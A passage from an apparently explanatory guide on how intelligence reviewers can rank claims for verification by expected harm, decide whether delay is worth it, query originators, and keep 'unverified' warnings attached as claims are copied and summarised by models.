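| Chance that it is wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Harm if it is | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that the source settles it | 0.9 | 1 |
| Score | 9 | 2 |
| Time needed | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Score per minute | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Ranking the claims by score per minute puts B first. But checking B leaves 25 minutes, too little to check A, so the reviewer prevents an expected harm of 2 instead of 9. Ranking by score per minute works well when there are many small checks and plenty of time, but poorly when one large check would take all the remaining time. The reviewer should first check the claim on which the action depends.

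The arithmetic doesn't always support that advice. Six claims like B would also take 30 minutes to check and would together score 12, more than A. But A would score higher than all six combined if its harm were 134 instead of 100, and nobody can estimate the harm of an armed boarding that precisely. A reviewer who leaves the central claim unchecked because of such a small difference is trusting the numbers too much.

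If most of the 30 minutes for claim A is spent waiting for a colleague to reach a terminal, the reviewer should send that request before checking claim B, then check B while waiting.

Because the source for A may not arrive in time, the reviewer should multiply A's score by the chance that it will. At 50%, A's score drops to 4.5, still more than double B's. A remains the better choice until the chance falls to about 22% (2 ÷ 9).

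The third factor depends on what the reviewer doubts. Opening A-1147 will almost certainly settle whether it mentions missiles. If the reviewer thinks the informant is lying, opening the same report may have only a 10% chance of settling that doubt, which cuts A's score from 9 to 1. The reviewer would then do better to ask the originator about the informant's record, or to look for evidence that doesn't come from him.

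An automated checker's verdict can also change the order. Suppose the only doubt about A is whether its source supports it, and A goes through the checker from the earlier example, which catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If the checker flags A, the chance that A is wrong rises from 10% to about 47%, and its score rises to about 42. If the checker passes A, the chance falls to about 2.4% and the score to 2.2, barely above B's. But if the checker shares the drafting model's blind spots and catches only half of the unsupported claims, A still scores about 5 after a pass, so a pass is a weak reason to move the central claim down the list.

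### When waiting is worth the cost

The same numbers are also useful for deciding whether to wait. Acting on claim A immediately has an expected harm of 10 (10% × 100). Checking first reduces this to 1, because there is a 10% chance that the source won't settle the question, but the delay itself may do harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm from the delay is less than 9.

If each minute of delay adds a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, waiting half an hour adds 6, and the reviewer should wait. An originator may take 24 hours to answer an urgent request, which would add 288. In that case the reviewer should look for another option, even if the originator is certain to answer.

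In practice, the harm from waiting rarely grows so evenly. It may be close to zero while a ship is in open water, then jump when the ship enters a port where nobody can board it. The commander needs to know when the opportunity to board will end, which may be later than the deadline on the draft. Following the ship until then keeps boarding possible, whereas a boarding can't be reversed. The false report on the Chinese ship shows how valuable a last check can be when forces are already moving.

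Canceling the action can also do harm. If canceling would do a harm of 50 when claim A is true, the expected harm of canceling is 45 (90% × 50), far more than the 10 from acting at once. A reviewer who rejects every unverified claim may therefore do more damage than one who lets some through. Canceling is the better choice only when the possible harm from acting on a false claim is very large compared with the benefit of acting on a true one.

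### If the source does not arrive

When time runs out, the reviewer can sometimes act on part of a claim. In the Unit X assessment, imagery may confirm that vehicles left the base even though nobody has confirmed missiles. That could justify moving a satellite or alerting nearby forces, but not striking the convoy. The confirmation has to be independent, since two reports can share a hidden origin, as the Iraq reporting did. The reviewer should also rewrite the sentence to say "vehicles", or readers will assume the imagery confirmed the whole claim.

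The best use of the last ten minutes is often to ask the originator a yes-or-no question, such as "Does A-1147 state that Unit X moved missiles on 3 May?" The originator can answer without naming an informant or releasing a passage, and usually in less time than it would take to write a tearline. ODNI's *Subsequent Use of Information* (2010) makes recipients responsible for judging the quality and reliability of information as well as they can, encourages them to contact the originating agency, and requires that agency to help "fully and substantially".

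The person replying should have A-1147 open, because someone who answers from memory may misremember the report in the same way the model misstated it. The reviewer should write down who replied, when, and the exact question. "I can't confirm that" may mean that the report doesn't mention missiles, that the person replying hasn't found it, or that secrecy rules forbid an answer, so the reviewer should treat the claim as unresolved.

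ODNI already requires recipients of ORCON reports to get the originator's permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action on the information. A commander's staff asking for permission to board a ship can ask in the same message whether the report identifies the cargo. An originator who only approves the use of a report may not have compared it with the model's sentence.

If nobody answers, the reviewer can pass the claim on with a warning. This suits a claim that readers need to know about but don't have to act on yet. It is a poor choice when the claim is the only justification for an irreversible action, because the commander faces the same uncertainty with less time. ODNI makes the agency that uses received information bear the risk of using it, which could tempt a busy reviewer to add a warning and leave the problem to the next office.

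A useful warning states what remains unchecked:

> Unverified at 14:20 on 6 May: nobody has compared "missiles" with report A-1147. Agency A received our request at 13:50.

The label "unverified" alone could mean that nobody opened the report, or that somebody did and distrusted the informant. If the label also identifies the report and a contact, the reader knows which report to ask for and whom to call.

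### Keeping the warning attached

Suppose another agency copies the sentence about missiles into its own paper and drops the warning. A week later, a model retrieves both papers and writes that two agencies have reported the move. A claim that nobody checked now looks confirmed, and each citation points to a real document that supports it.

The warning that a claim is unverified can be lost without any carelessness that a supervisor would notice. If people keep the warning 90% of the time they copy the claim, it survives five rounds of copying only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Retrieval software also splits documents into passages, which may separate a warning at the top of a page from the claim. A model that summarizes the text can drop "unverified" as easily as it drops "possibly".

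ODNI requires anyone who reuses intelligence to carry its control markings into the new format, unless the originator agrees otherwise. Control markings limit who may read or receive information, so the rule doesn't cover a note that a claim is unchecked. An agency may create control markings for internal use, but it can't use them on information it sends to other agencies. It would therefore have to remove an internal "unverified" marking before sending the claim to the readers who know least about it.

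Agencies can propose new markings for the whole intelligence community, and "unverified" seems a good candidate. The marking should appear in the same sentence as the claim and in a machine-readable label attached to the passage, so that ordinary software can restore it when a model leaves it out. Existing rules require later users to cite enough detail to identify the original information, so someone who finds an old warning can use that citation to ask whether anybody has checked the claim since.

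If drafters put the marking on every sentence to protect themselves, readers would soon stop noticing it. An agency could reserve it for claims that affect a decision and name someone to check each one by a set date. Only someone who has compared the claim with its source should remove the marking, and they should record their name and the date when they do. If the claim was wrong, they should send a correction to everyone who received the claim.
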